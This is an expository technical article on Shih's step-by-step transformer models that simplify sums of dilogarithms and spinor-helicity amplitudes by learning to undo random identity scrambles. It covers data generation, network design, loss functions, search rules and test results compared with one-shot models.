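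The program has less freedom in choosing the other terms. A massless particle's momentum is a product of two spinors, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the momentum unchanged. This change must multiply every term of an amplitude by the same factor, and all the terms must have the same physical units. Every numerator therefore needs the same total number of brackets. For each particle, the number of angle brackets containing its label minus the number of square brackets containing it must also be the same in every numerator. The program finds suitable terms by solving these conditions as equations in whole numbers. For example, if the first numerator is ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩, the only other products allowed are ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ and ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩.

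A target made this way is short, but it isn't always as short as possible. For example, the program could write the numerator ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩ − ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩, which the Schouten identity reduces to ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩. In *Fast, training-free simplification of spinor-helicity amplitudes* (2026), the physicists Yifan Fei and Zhen Liu reported that a search found an expression with fewer numerator brackets than the target in 32 of 296 five-point test problems published by Cheung and colleagues. A trajectory that ends at such a target still contains only valid moves, but it gives the network no example of the moves that would simplify the target further.

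The program scrambles each target with one to three random identities. A typical move solves an identity for one bracket and substitutes the result. The Schouten identity, for instance, allows the replacement

⟨12⟩ → (⟨13⟩⟨24⟩ − ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩) / ⟨34⟩.

To undo this, the program can solve the same identity for ⟨13⟩, which gives (⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩) / ⟨24⟩. After substitution, the two terms with ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩ cancel and ⟨34⟩ cancels against the denominator, leaving ⟨12⟩. Solving for ⟨24⟩, ⟨14⟩ or ⟨23⟩ would also work, and the search records every move that works.

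Like Cheung and colleagues, Shih multiplied some terms by fractions equal to one and added pairs of terms that cancel, which makes the training expressions more varied.

Shih generated 500,000 trajectories for each number of particles. These gave 950,000 single steps for four-point amplitudes, 944,000 for five-point and 921,000 for six-point, or just under two steps per trajectory.

### A correct answer at every step

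The program that Dersy and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning earned a point for each new shortest sum. In the worked example, that rule would give one point for any of the three moves that leave three terms. One of these is the recorded duplication. The other two reflect either 2 Li₂(x+1) or −3 Li₂(−x), which merges those two terms into one. However, 2 Li₂(x+1) was supposed to cancel −2 Li₂(x/(x+1)), so after the merger it takes four more moves to reach a single dilogarithm, compared with two after the duplication.

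Some good moves also earn no reward. Reflecting −2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) leaves four terms and earns nothing, although it begins another three-move solution. The program can learn which moves were worthwhile only by continuing until later rewards arrive. If it chose at random among all available moves, it would complete a three-move solution of this example about once in 85 attempts, and longer scrambles would be much harder.

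An oracle trajectory gives a correct move at every step, including steps that don't shorten the expression. For example, the second move in the worked example leaves the number of terms at three.

The examples are also reusable. The reinforcement learning method that Dersy and colleagues used learns only from attempts by the current version of the network, so it needs new attempts after each update. They gave this as a reason for its slow training. Oracle trajectories don't depend on the network, and Shih went through the same dilogarithm examples 200 times.

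However, an oracle trajectory doesn't list every good move. The reflection that starts another three-move solution is as good as the recorded duplication, but training counts it as wrong in this example. Other examples partly correct for this. A scramble that made the same moves in a different order, with the duplication first, would produce the same final expression, but the recorded answer would be the reflection. Across many scrambles, the network can learn to give some probability to both moves.

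### Roundabout routes

A recorded solution can also be much longer than necessary. Suppose a scramble applies reflection, inversion, reflection, inversion and reflection to Li₂(x). The argument changes as follows:

x → 1−x → 1/(1−x) → x/(x−1) → (x−1)/x → 1/x

The five-move scramble produces −Li₂(1/x), which a single inversion turns back into Li₂(x). The oracle trajectory instead reverses all five moves and gives reflection as the correct first move. The rule against immediately repeating an identity does not prevent this, because the scramble alternates between two identities.

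Takano's argument that short scrambles are individually more likely than long ones applies here too. If the generator scrambles a lone dilogarithm and chooses equally among the allowed moves, it starts with an inversion one time in three and produces this five-move sequence at most one time in 48. The training data will therefore pair −Li₂(1/x) with inversion at least 16 times as often as this detour pairs it with reflection. This bias toward shorter solutions is only a tendency, but in tests on dilogarithms the trained model needed fewer moves on average than the scrambles had used.

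Amplitude scrambles can also contain a lot of redundancy. Fei and Liu scrambled one six-point amplitude with 30 random moves, and their search returned to the target in 13.

### Expressions unlike the training examples

Random scrambles can differ a lot from the problems physicists need to solve. When Shih extended the method to loop integrals, unscrambling a training example meant turning a sum of many integrals into a single simple one, but the real task was to turn a single complicated integral into a sum of simple ones. The network's first choice at each step was no longer good enough, so he had to add a more elaborate search.

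Shih's amplitude models were trained on expressions scrambled with one to three identities. Fei and Liu tested them on expressions far from anything in the training set, scrambled with 15 to 30 moves. They rejected any scrambling move that would push the numerator above a certain number of brackets. With a limit of 60 brackets, the models reduced the numerator to the target's number of brackets in at least 98% of cases, for every number of particles and scrambling moves tested.

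Expression size affected the success rate much more than the number of scrambling moves did. When Fei and Liu raised the limit from 60 to 250 brackets, the success rate fell by 21 to 42 percentage points. Changing the number of moves at a fixed limit made a difference of at most 13 percentage points. Some of the fall for four-point amplitudes occurred because the model's design lets it encode only eight different brackets per term and rewrite only ten terms individually. But success also fell by at least 21 percentage points for five- and six-point amplitudes, so training on small scrambles does not fully prepare the network for large expressions.

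### Compounding errors

A well-known objection to training by imitation is that errors can compound. A network that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver sees almost no examples of a car drifting off the road. A small steering error may put it in a position the recordings never showed, where it is more likely to make another error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) described this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

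The damage can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has H steps and gives at most one point for each, and the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε at any step where the expert would know what to do. It makes about εH mistakes, and each can spoil up to H steps, so the loss can reach roughly εH² points (though never more than H). With an error rate of 1%, the loss can reach about 1 point out of 10 in a ten-step task and 9 out of 30 in a thirty-step task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for help during its own attempts.

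Shih replies, in part, that scrambling produces training expressions at every level of difficulty, from nearly simple to highly scrambled, so the network has usually trained on expressions similar to the one a mistake produces.

This is more convincing for algebra than for driving, because a wrong move in algebra is much like one more scrambling move. In the worked example, suppose the model duplicates (3/2) Li₂(x²) by mistake and gets −(3/2) Li₂(−x²) + (3/4) Li₂(x⁴). A four-move scramble could have produced the same expression, and the limit for one-term targets is five moves. Duplicating the term with −x² then reverses the mistake.

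This protection is limited because several mistakes in a row can make an expression larger than the training examples, and Fei and Liu found that the models do worse on large expressions. Their finding that extra scrambling moves make little difference is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out mistakes compounding, since a heavily scrambled expression may be only a few moves from its target.

Shih's reply also concerns the program after training, when it never repeats a move from the same expression. This keeps it from looping. For amplitudes, it can also return to an earlier, simpler expression and try the network's next choice there.

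## How the network chooses the next move

The four-term expression from the worked example shows how the network chooses a move:

2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) − 3 Li₂(−x) + (3/2) Li₂(x²)

Twelve moves are possible here, and the recorded correct one is to duplicate −3 Li₂(−x).

### Turning terms into numbers

Shih's program first turns each dilogarithm term into a list of 17 numbers. Six of them hold the coefficients of the polynomial in the argument's numerator, six hold those of the denominator, and one is a flag that marks the list as a real term. The other four carry the remaining information about the term, including the number in front. With the constant term first, the polynomials in the example have these coefficients:

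| Term | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Li₂(x+1) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −2 Li₂(x/(x+1)) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −3 Li₂(−x) | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (3/2) Li₂(x²) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The network always receives 15 lists. This expression fills four of them, and the flag marks the other eleven as empty.

Six coefficients are enough to describe a polynomial of degree 5. Two duplications can produce polynomials of degree 8, which need nine, so the network gets an incomplete description of those terms. Two different terms could have the same list of coefficients. The algebra software still works on the full expression, so the only risk is a poor choice of move.

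### Comparing the terms

The network converts each list of 17 numbers into a list of 64, using the same weights for every term. Three successive layers, each with two parts, then update these lists.

The first part is attention, which mixes information between terms. From the list for each term i, the network computes three shorter lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The update for term i is

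Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

and d is the length of a query. The numbers αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so the update is an average over all the terms in which some count more than others.

In the example, duplicating −3 Li₂(−x) is worthwhile only because (3/2) Li₂(x²) cancels the new term with x². Suppose that, after training, the values of q·k/√d are 0, 0, 1 and 3 when the query comes from −3 Li₂(−x) and the keys come from the four terms in order. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so (3/2) Li₂(x²) gets 81% of the weight, and the new list for −3 Li₂(−x) mostly reflects that term. Each layer does this four times in parallel with different weights, so a term's new list can combine several kinds of information.

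The second part of a layer passes each term's list separately through a small network with 128 intermediate numbers. In a standard design, three layers of this size contain about 100,000 weights. The whole dilogarithm network has about 165,000 weights, which is very few for a transformer.

A transformer for language also needs a code for the position of each word, because word order distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog." Shih left these codes out because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. The attention formula adds up contributions from all the terms, so reordering the terms reorders the network's outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Four terms have 24 possible orders and fifteen have more than a trillion, and the network doesn't have to learn that they are all the same expression. Order did matter in the reinforcement learning program that Dersy and colleagues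 built, because the program could apply identities only to the first term.

### From scores to a move

After the third layer, each term's list also contains information about the rest of the expression. The same small output network turns each term's list into three scores, one each for reflecting, inverting and duplicating that term. With fifteen slots and three identities, there are 15 × 3 = 45 possible moves.

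For a four-term expression, 33 of the 45 moves would act on empty slots. The program masks them, which means that it replaces their scores with minus infinity. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

π(a|s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

where s is the current expression and zₐ is the score of move a. Since exp(−∞) is zero, an illegal move has no chance at all.

Suppose the correct duplication has a score of 3, the other two moves that shorten the example have a score of 1, and the remaining nine legal moves have a score of 0. The correct move then gets a probability of 58%, the other two shortening moves get 8% each, and the rest get 3% each. If the 33 illegal moves had not been removed and had scores of 0, together they would get almost half of the total probability, and the correct move would drop to 30%.

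Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce −ln π, where π is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. This loss is zero when that probability is 100%, 0.54 when it is 58%, and 2.48 when the network spreads its probability evenly over the twelve legal moves.

### Describing an amplitude term

For amplitudes, the list for a term has to describe a product of brackets. The four-point network allows up to eight different brackets per term and uses ten numbers for each. One gives the type (angle or square), one gives the power, and four identify each of the two particles. Particle 3, for example, becomes 0, 0, 1, 0. Storing it as 3 would imply that it lies halfway between particles 2 and 4, but the labels are only names. Two more numbers give the sign and size of the coefficient, and a flag shows whether the term's slot is in use, for a total of 2 + 8 × 10 + 1 = 83 numbers.

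Some expressions exceed the network's limits on brackets and terms. Fei and Liu found that 87% of their four-point test expressions were within these limits when they capped the numerator at 60 brackets, but only 33% were when they raised the cap to 150. The model still reduced 85–90% of the expressions in the group with the higher cap to the target's number of brackets, so more than half of that group must have started outside the limits and still been reduced. One move can rewrite a bracket throughout an expression, so the model may be able to shrink an oversized expression until it fits.

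### Counting the moves on an amplitude

A move on an amplitude combines three choices: which bracket to replace, where to replace it, and which version of an identity to use.

Each pair of particles has an angle bracket and a square bracket, so n particles have n(n−1) brackets in total. The program can replace the chosen bracket everywhere in the expression or in a single term. The networks for four and five particles have ten slots for single terms, and the six-particle network has 30. Including the option to replace the bracket everywhere, there are 11 or 31 choices.

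The number of identity versions is easiest to count for one bracket, such as ⟨12⟩ in a four-particle amplitude.

The Schouten identity needs two other particles, and only 3 and 4 are available, so it has one version.

Momentum conservation has six. One choice is which particle to keep. Keeping particle 1 means solving

⟨12⟩[2b] + ⟨13⟩[3b] + ⟨14⟩[4b] = 0

for ⟨12⟩, where b can be 1, 3 or 4. Taking b = 3, for instance, gives ⟨12⟩ = ⟨14⟩[34]/[23]. Keeping particle 2 gives three more versions.

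The momentum-squared identities have four versions because the group that contains particles 1 and 2 can also contain particle 3, particle 4, both or neither. If it contains neither, the identity is ⟨12⟩[21] = ⟨34⟩[43]. If only particle 3 is added, particle 4 is alone on the other side and its squared momentum is zero, so ⟨12⟩[21] + ⟨13⟩[31] + ⟨23⟩[32] = 0.

For n particles, the same reasoning gives (n−2)(n−3)/2 versions of the Schouten identity, 2(n−1) of momentum conservation and 2ⁿ⁻² of the momentum-squared identities. Fei and Liu, whose search uses the same identities, get the same totals.

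| | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Places | 11 | 11 | 31 |
| Schouten versions | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Momentum-conservation versions | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Momentum-squared versions | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| All identity versions | 11 | 19 | 32 |
| Moves (brackets × places × versions) | 1,452 | 4,180 | 29,760 |

The number of moves grows sevenfold from five particles to six, more because of the network's design than because of the physics. The number of brackets grows by a factor of 1.5 and the number of identity versions by 1.7, but the number of places grows by 2.8 because Shih allowed for longer expressions. With ten term slots, the six-point network would have 10,560 moves.

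Moves on a single term are useful when a replacement helps in one term and does harm in another. Suppose a numerator is

⟨12⟩⟨34⟩X + ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩X + ⟨12⟩Y,

where X and Y are products of other brackets. The Schouten identity turns the first term into ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩X − ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩X, and the second part of this cancels the numerator's middle term. Replacing ⟨12⟩ everywhere would also split the term with Y in two. In a 13-move derivation that Fei and Liu printed in full, six moves change a single term and seven change the whole numerator.

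### Scoring moves from a summary

A move on a sum of dilogarithms changes one term, so the network can compute the move's score from that term's list. An amplitude move can replace a bracket in several terms at once, so one term's list isn't enough to score it. The amplitude networks therefore include an extra list alongside those for the terms. This list starts with the same numbers for every expression, and attention adds information from all the terms. After the third layer, it summarizes the whole expression, and an output layer uses it to compute the scores of all 1,452, 4,180 or 29,760 moves.

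The program masks most of these scores because their moves are illegal. For example, the five-point expression that reduces to the Parke–Taylor formula in one move has four terms and ten different brackets in its numerator. There are 18 ways to pick a term and a bracket in it. If moves act only on the numerator, as they do in the version that Fei and Liu describe, at most (10 + 18) × 19 = 532 of the 4,180 moves are legal, so the program masks at least 87% of the scores.

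The output layer is also large. Shih gives about 165,000 weights for the amplitude networks too, but a standard layer connecting 64 summary numbers to 29,760 scores needs about 1.9 million. With such a layer, the six-point network would be much larger than the dilogarithm network.

Numbering the terms causes another difficulty. Shih describes the amplitude networks as using the same transformer as the dilogarithm network, which has no position codes. Without these codes, the network computes the same summary however the program numbers the terms, so its score for replacing ⟨12⟩ in term 3 can't depend on which term is number 3. The network can learn to use such moves reliably only if the algebra software always sorts the terms by their content, so that the set of terms determines which one comes third.

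For loop integrals, Shih switched to a network that scores each legal move separately. Shih (2026) explains in *Learning to Unscramble Feynman Loop Integrals with SAILIR* that a fixed output layer would use most of its capacity on masked moves, and that scoring moves separately makes their numbering irrelevant.

### Training with several correct moves

For dilogarithms, each combination of an identity and a term gives a different result, so at most one move restores the previous expression. For amplitudes, several moves often do. The program that prepares the training data records about 6.2 equivalent moves per step on average. If there are k of them, a₁ to aₖ, training minimises

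L = −Σᵢ (1/k) log π(aᵢ|s).

This is called a multi-label loss. With k = 6, it takes the following values:

| Probabilities | L |
|---|---|
| 1/6 for each correct move | 1.79 |
| 1/12 for each correct move, the other half on wrong moves | 2.48 |
| 95% for one correct move, 1% for each of the other five | 3.85 |

The lowest possible loss is log 6 = 1.79, which the network reaches only by dividing its probability equally among the correct moves. The last row has the highest loss, even though a network with those probabilities would almost certainly make a correct move.

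Shih reports that this loss raised the solve rate for four-point amplitudes to 98%, from 73% with training on a single correct move per example. The formula alone does not explain such a large gain. If the program draws the single label at random from the six equivalent moves, the loss in the last row of the table is 0.05 for the favoured move and 4.61 for each of the others. The average is (0.05 + 5 × 4.61)/6 = 3.85, the same as the multi-label loss.

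The two averages agree for any set of probabilities because the multi-label loss is defined as the average of the six single-label losses. The average corrections to the network therefore agree too. In the middle row, a single label pushes the score of the drawn move up by 11/12 and the scores of the other five correct moves down by 1/12 each. The multi-label loss pushes all six up by 1/12, which is also the average effect of the random labels. Random labels make training noisier but don't change its average direction.

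The way the program picked the single label may therefore account for much of the gain. If it always used the first correct move that the search found, the network had to learn which correct move comes first in the program's list, as well as the algebra. Training would then have penalised it for preferring any of the other five. The program may instead have drawn a label at random once and kept it for all 200 passes through the data, so that the network began to memorise arbitrary choices. This seems less likely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points, since the network had several training examples for every weight. Drawing a new label on each pass might have worked about as well as the multi-label loss.

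Dividing the probability equally among the correct moves can also lead a program that always takes the most probable move to choose a wrong one. If six correct moves share 78% of the probability equally, each has 13%, so the program would choose a wrong move that has 15%. Using the negative logarithm of the correct moves' total probability as the loss would not favor an equal division.

### Rules for solving

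The basic unscrambling model is greedy. Shih added three rules, one that applies to both types of expression and two that apply only to amplitudes.

For both types, the program never makes the same move twice from the same expression. The network has no memory, and it always gives the same probabilities for the same input. If its first choice for both Li₂(x) and −Li₂(1−x) is reflection, a purely greedy program will go back and forth between them forever. Shih's program records each expression it has reached and the moves it made from there, and masks those moves when the expression comes up again. On its second visit to Li₂(x), the program has to invert or duplicate, although it can still take long detours.

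For amplitudes, the program also rejects any move that would add more than one term. Shih tried several limits and found that one extra term worked best for every number of particles, with the largest benefit at six points. The identities themselves suggest why. If a move replaces a bracket in a single term, the number of terms that take its place, before any cancellation, is as follows:

| Identity | Four-point | Six-point |
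|---|---|---|
| Schouten | 2 | 2 |
| Momentum conservation | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Momentum squared | 1–5 | 5–14 |

A limit of one extra term always allows a Schouten move on a single term. At six points, it allows the other identities only when enough of the new terms cancel or combine with existing ones. In one of Fei and Liu's derivations, for example, a momentum-squared move replaces one term with nine, yet the numerator shrinks from twelve terms to six. The program therefore has to carry out the algebra to check whether a move is within the limit. The limit may also block a solution that needs a larger temporary increase in a single move, although it allows several one-term increases in a row.

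The last rule is backtracking. While working on an amplitude, the program saves expressions that have fewer brackets than the ones just before and after them. If it runs out of steps or time without solving the problem, it returns to the best saved expression and tries the network's next choice from there. It can backtrack up to ten times. In the tests, the program uses the size of the target to determine whether it has solved the problem. A physicist with a new calculation has no target, and would have to let the program run to its limits and take the shortest expression it found.

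Time limits make the results depend slightly on the computer. Shih describes a limit of 30 seconds per move and two to three minutes per expression. Fei and Liu, who ran the released networks with Shih's settings, say the 30 seconds applies to each backtracking attempt. Their timings fit this description better, since they work out to an average of about four minutes per unsolved expression, compared with one to five seconds per solved one. Their runs left 10, 38 and 61 expressions unsolved at four, five and six points, compared with 11, 36 and 63 in Shih's. Shih used the same six-point test set but slightly smaller versions of the other two.

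Few expressions need backtracking, but for those that do it makes a considerable difference:

| | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions that needed backtracking | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Share of these that it solved | 84% | 41% | 53% |
| Gain in overall solve rate (percentage points) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Elsewhere in the preprint, Shih says backtracking recovers about 72% of failures. This is close to what the final results imply. The percentages in the top row of the table correspond to roughly 420 expressions that the first attempt failed to solve, and only 110 remained unsolved at the end, a drop of about 74%. But the three recovery rates in the table average only about 54% when weighted by the number of expressions. The biggest discrepancy is at five points, where a recovery rate of 41% would leave about 90 expressions unsolved instead of 36. Shih may have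 measured the rates in the table before he added the limit on extra terms, or with a stricter definition of success. In either case, the 74% would mix two different measurements, and the true recovery rate would remain uncertain.

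## Tests on sums of dilogarithms

A program can shorten an expression and still leave it longer than it needs to be, so Shih scored every result two ways. Source-relative success means the output is simpler than the input. Target-relative success means the output is no larger than the target, the simple expression the generator scrambled to make the test case. If the generator turns two terms into eleven and the program reduces them to five, that is a source-relative success and a target-relative failure.

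For dilogarithms, Shih measures size only by the number of terms, regardless of how complicated their arguments are. For amplitudes, he counts both terms and brackets, including those in the denominator, with ⟨12⟩³ counting as three brackets. Target-relative success for amplitudes requires that neither count be higher than the target's. Source-relative success requires that at least one count be lower than the input's and the other no higher.

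Neither criterion requires the program to find the target itself. If the target is 3 Li₂(x), then −3 Li₂(1−x) is equally acceptable. The output must also have the same value as the input, but this needs checking only for a one-shot model.

### The test set

Shih used the 5,000 expressions that Dersy and colleagues had set aside to test their one-shot model. The generator that produced them started with zero to three dilogarithms, added up to three cancelling pairs, and applied up to ten identities.

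Shih removed 164 expressions that also appeared anywhere in a training trajectory, ignoring the order of their terms. He also removed 128 expressions that had no more terms than their targets, since there was nothing to simplify. This happens, for example, when the generator adds no cancelling pairs and only reflects and inverts the existing terms. The two groups had 29 expressions in common, which left 4,737 for the test.

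Many of these are harder than Shih's training examples because they have more scrambling moves or more cancelling pairs.

### Results

The unscrambling model missed the target size in 6 of the 4,737 cases, and in 2 of those it did not shorten the expression at all. Shih re-ran the one-shot model from Dersy and colleagues on the same expressions, and it failed on 399 (8.4%).

| | Expressions | Unscrambling model, source-relative failures | Unscrambling model, target-relative failures | One-shot model, failures |
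|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terms in target** | | | | |
| 0 | 810 | 0 | 1 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 1 | 902 | 1 | 2 | 41 (4.5%) |
| 2 | 1,160 | 1 | 2 | 104 (9.0%) |
| 3 | 1,865 | 0 | 1 | 253 (13.6%) |
| **Scrambling moves** | | | | |
| 1–5 | 2,043 | 0 | 0 | 104 (5.1%) |
| 6 | 546 | 1 | 1 | 37 (6.8%) |
| 7 | 554 | 1 | 2 | 60 (10.8%) |
| 8 | 562 | 0 | 0 | 50 (8.9%) |
| 9 | 577 | 0 | 2 | 82 (14.2%) |
| 10 | 455 | 0 | 1 | 66 (14.5%) |

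The one-shot model has a single column because the two criteria gave the same result for it. Every answer it gave that was equal to the input was also as short as the target.

The model fails more often when the answer has more terms. It was right 95.5% of the time for one term, 91.0% for two, and 86.4% for three. If it had the same chance of getting each term right independently, it would be right 91.1% of the time for two terms and 87.0% for three. The close match suggests that most of its errors come from writing out the terms of the answer. When the answer is zero, there are no terms to write, and the model almost never fails.

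The one-shot model's wrong answers are also hard to spot. In their own test, Dersy and colleagues found that 97% of its answers had the expected number of terms but only 91% were correct, so at least two thirds of the wrong answers had the right length. When the unscrambling model fails, its output is too long but still correct, so a physicist could use it or continue simplifying it by hand.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-shot model because Shih allowed it only one guess per expression. Extra guesses helped the one-shot models for amplitudes, and they would probably have reduced the 399 failures too, though it is unclear by how much.

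The one-shot model failed on 399 expressions and the unscrambling model failed on 6. Only one expression was in both groups, so running both models and checking the one-shot answers would have solved all but that one.

### Longer scrambles and shorter solutions

About a third of the test expressions (1,594) had eight to ten scrambling moves, more than any example in the unscrambling model's training. The model missed the target size in 3 of these, a success rate of 99.8%, and in 3 of the 3,143 with seven moves or fewer, a success rate of 99.9%. Shih concludes that the model lost no performance beyond its training range. Three failures in 1,594 are too few to rule out a small loss, because they are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.55%. But any loss is much smaller than that of the one-shot model, whose failure rate roughly doubled from 6.4% to 12.4% even though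 its training had included scrambles of up to ten moves.

In training, the limit was seven scrambling moves for three-term targets and lower for smaller targets. Five of the six failures had more moves than any training example with a target of the same size. The exception, a two-term target with six moves, was at the limit.

Shih attributes the good performance on longer scrambles to working step by step. That is plausible, but Fan, Jejjala and Lei (2026) report in *Machine learning modularity* that a one-shot model also performed well on scrambles substantially deeper than those in its training data. Their model was trained to simplify expressions in elliptic Gamma functions, which are distantly related to the dilogarithm and appear in string theory.

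The unscrambling model also used fewer moves on average than the generator had used to scramble the expressions. The ratio was 0.90 for two-move scrambles and 0.80 for ten-move scrambles, so the model took about eight moves to undo ten. Shih attributes this to the model learning to bypass the redundant moves in random scrambles.

Part of the saving, however, comes from the way he defines success. Suppose the generator starts with

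3 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) − 2 Li₂(x+1),

then inverts the last term and reflects the first. The result is

−3 Li₂(1−x) + 2 Li₂(x+1) + 2 Li₂(1/(x+1)).

Inverting the last term again cancels the pair and leaves −3 Li₂(1−x). This has one term, like the target, so the program succeeds in one move without undoing the reflection. The average ratio does not distinguish these savings from real shortcuts. It also does not show how close the model comes to the shortest solution, which can be much shorter than the scramble.

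### Two of the failures

The most surprising failure is an expression that equals zero. The generator used nine moves to make it, and the model reduced its five terms to two. The arguments are ratios of polynomials of degree up to 8, but all of them can be written in terms of

A = (2x²−x−2)/(x²+x−2).

The input is then

−3 Li₂(A) + 3 Li₂(1−1/A) − (3/2) Li₂(1−1/A²) − (3/2) Li₂(1/(1+A²)) − (3/4) Li₂(1/A⁴).

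The last three terms add up to zero, which is easier to see with u = 1/A². Reflecting the first of the three gives (3/2) Li₂(u). The second is −(3/2) Li₂(u/(1+u)), which becomes (3/2) Li₂(−u) after a reflection, an inversion and another reflection. By the duplication rule, these two add up to (3/4) Li₂(u²), which cancels the third.

The model eliminated all three of these terms, which was the difficult part. The shortest expression it found was

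−3 Li₂(A) − 3 Li₂(1−A).

Reflecting either term makes the sum zero, so the model was one move away from solving the problem. Reflection and inversion connect the six versions of a dilogarithm in a ring:

A, 1−A, 1/(1−A), A/(A−1), (A−1)/A, 1/A, and back to A.

The second term of the input has the argument 1−1/A, or (A−1)/A. Two moves in one direction, or four in the other, would have turned it into A. In the model's best expression, it had gone through three of the four moves on the longer route. Either the network ranked another move above the final reflection, or the run ended right after the third move.

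Another of the six failures has a similar flaw. The model reduced eleven terms to seven, and with y = 2x−1, three of the seven were

−4 Li₂(y) − 4 Li₂(−y) − 2 Li₂(y²).

Duplicating the middle term reduces all three to −4 Li₂(y²), which leaves five terms. The target has two, so this move would not have solved the problem, but it was an immediate improvement that the model missed. A program that tested every legal move on the best expression, and made any that shortened it, would have solved the first of these problems and made progress on the second. It would have had only 6 moves to test in the first case and 21 in the second.

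In another failure, the expression grew. It began with four terms, had a two-term target, and ended with eight terms after 50 moves. With

a = (x²−3x−3)/(x²−x−1) and b = 1−a²,

the input is

5 Li₂(−a) + 6 Li₂((1−x)/x) − (5/2) Li₂(−b) − (5/4) Li₂(1−b²).

The term with (1−x)/x belongs in the answer and can stay as it is. Four moves reduce the rest to a single term:

| Move | Result, leaving out 6 Li₂((1−x)/x) |
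|---|---|
| Reflect −(5/4) Li₂(1−b²) | 5 Li₂(−a) − (5/2) Li₂(−b) + (5/4) Li₂(b²) |
| Duplicate −(5/2) Li₂(−b) | 5 Li₂(−a) + (5/2) Li₂(b) |
| Reflect (5/2) Li₂(b) | 5 Li₂(−a) − (5/2) Li₂(a²) |
| Duplicate 5 Li₂(−a) | −5 Li₂(a) |

No move in this solution lengthens the expression, but the order of the moves matters. The model's eight terms include −5 Li₂(a), −(5/2) Li₂(−a²) and (5/4) Li₂(a⁴). These three come from applying the duplication identity to 5 Li₂(−a) too early, when the resulting a² term has nothing to cancel with, and then applying the identity again to that term.

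A limit on the length of the network's input may explain the mistake. The term with 1−b² has polynomials of degree 8 when written out in x, and these are too long for the network to receive in full. It may therefore have been unable to recognise that this term was related to the one with −b. The only other expression that the model failed to shorten at all also contains polynomials of degree 8. However, the model did remove a degree-8 term from the expression equal to zero.

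### Limits of the test

The test expressions come from the same kind of generator as the training data, with the same small polynomials and the same three identities. Even after exact matches are removed, an expression with 3 Li₂(x) can stay in the test when a training example had 4 Li₂(x), although the same moves may solve both. The near-perfect score therefore shows that the model can undo this type of scramble. It is much weaker evidence that the model can simplify sums from real loop calculations, which can be far too long for the network's 15 slots.

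A run counts as successful if the expression reaches the target size at any point, even if the model would have lengthened it again afterwards. This does not inflate the results much, because a physicist could keep the shortest expression from the run. However, the physicist could not tell whether that expression was as short as possible. In four of the six failures, the model shortened the sum without reaching the target size, and a physicist could easily mistake the result for a finished simplification.

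The target may not be the shortest form. Dersy and colleagues note that their generator can produce a target containing both Li₂(x) and Li₂(1−x), which a reflection would combine into one term. In rare cases, their one-shot model gave an answer with fewer terms than the target.

The restriction to three identities makes the problem considerably easier. Setting y = x² in the five-term identity, for example, shows that, apart from logarithms and constants,

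Li₂(x) + Li₂(x²) + Li₂(1/(1+x+x²)) + Li₂(1−x³) + Li₂((1+x)/(1+x+x²)) = 0.

The unscrambling model has no move that applies the five-term identity, and none of its fifteen legal moves shortens the sum. Adding this identity would be harder than adding a fourth move for each term, because each of the infinitely many choices of y gives a different move.

The five-term identity, together with reflection, inversion and duplication, is enough to derive every dilogarithm identity whose arguments are ratios of polynomials in one variable. Hakimoglu-Brown (2026), in *Collapsing Fifty Dilogarithm Arguments to Five Terms over ℚ(u, √(4−3u²))*, credits this theorem to Wojtkowiak and gives an example of how hard such derivations can be to find. Proving a new identity with five dilogarithms took ten applications of the five-term identity, which produced fifty terms that cancelled or combined to leave the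 desired five. Hakimoglu-Brown found the identity by comparing two integrals, and considered it unrealistic to find the ten applications from scratch. None of the scrambles in Shih's test is comparably complex.

Shih also did not test how well a search without training would do on these expressions. Dersy and colleagues reported 91% for best-first search, but on their easier set, in which every expression reduces to zero. The closest comparison is with the 810 such expressions in Shih's test, where the unscrambling model failed only once, but the simple search used by Dersy and colleagues is a weak standard. A search that kept its alternatives and ran longer might do much better. Fei and Liu later tested such a search, but only on amplitudes.

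## Tests on scattering amplitudes

Shih first tested the amplitude networks on the scrambled expressions that Cheung and colleagues had published for their one-shot models. These are fairly short, averaging about four terms for four particles, seven for five and ten for six. Shih then tested the networks on expressions for a real process, the scattering of five gluons. These average about 90 terms, far more than the network can take in at once, so Shih also had to split them up and use a beam search.

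### Results on scrambled expressions

The published test sets contain about 10,000 expressions for each number of particles. Shih removed 128 that were already at least as simple as their targets, nearly all of them with four particles, and 37 that appeared in his training trajectories. He then re-ran the one-shot models on the rest. Each model had 20 guesses per expression, and an expression counted as solved if any correct guess met the standard.

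| | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test expressions | 9,869 | 10,256 | 9,934 |
| **Target-relative failures** | | | |
| Unscrambling model | 11 (0.11%) | 36 (0.35%) | 63 (0.63%) |
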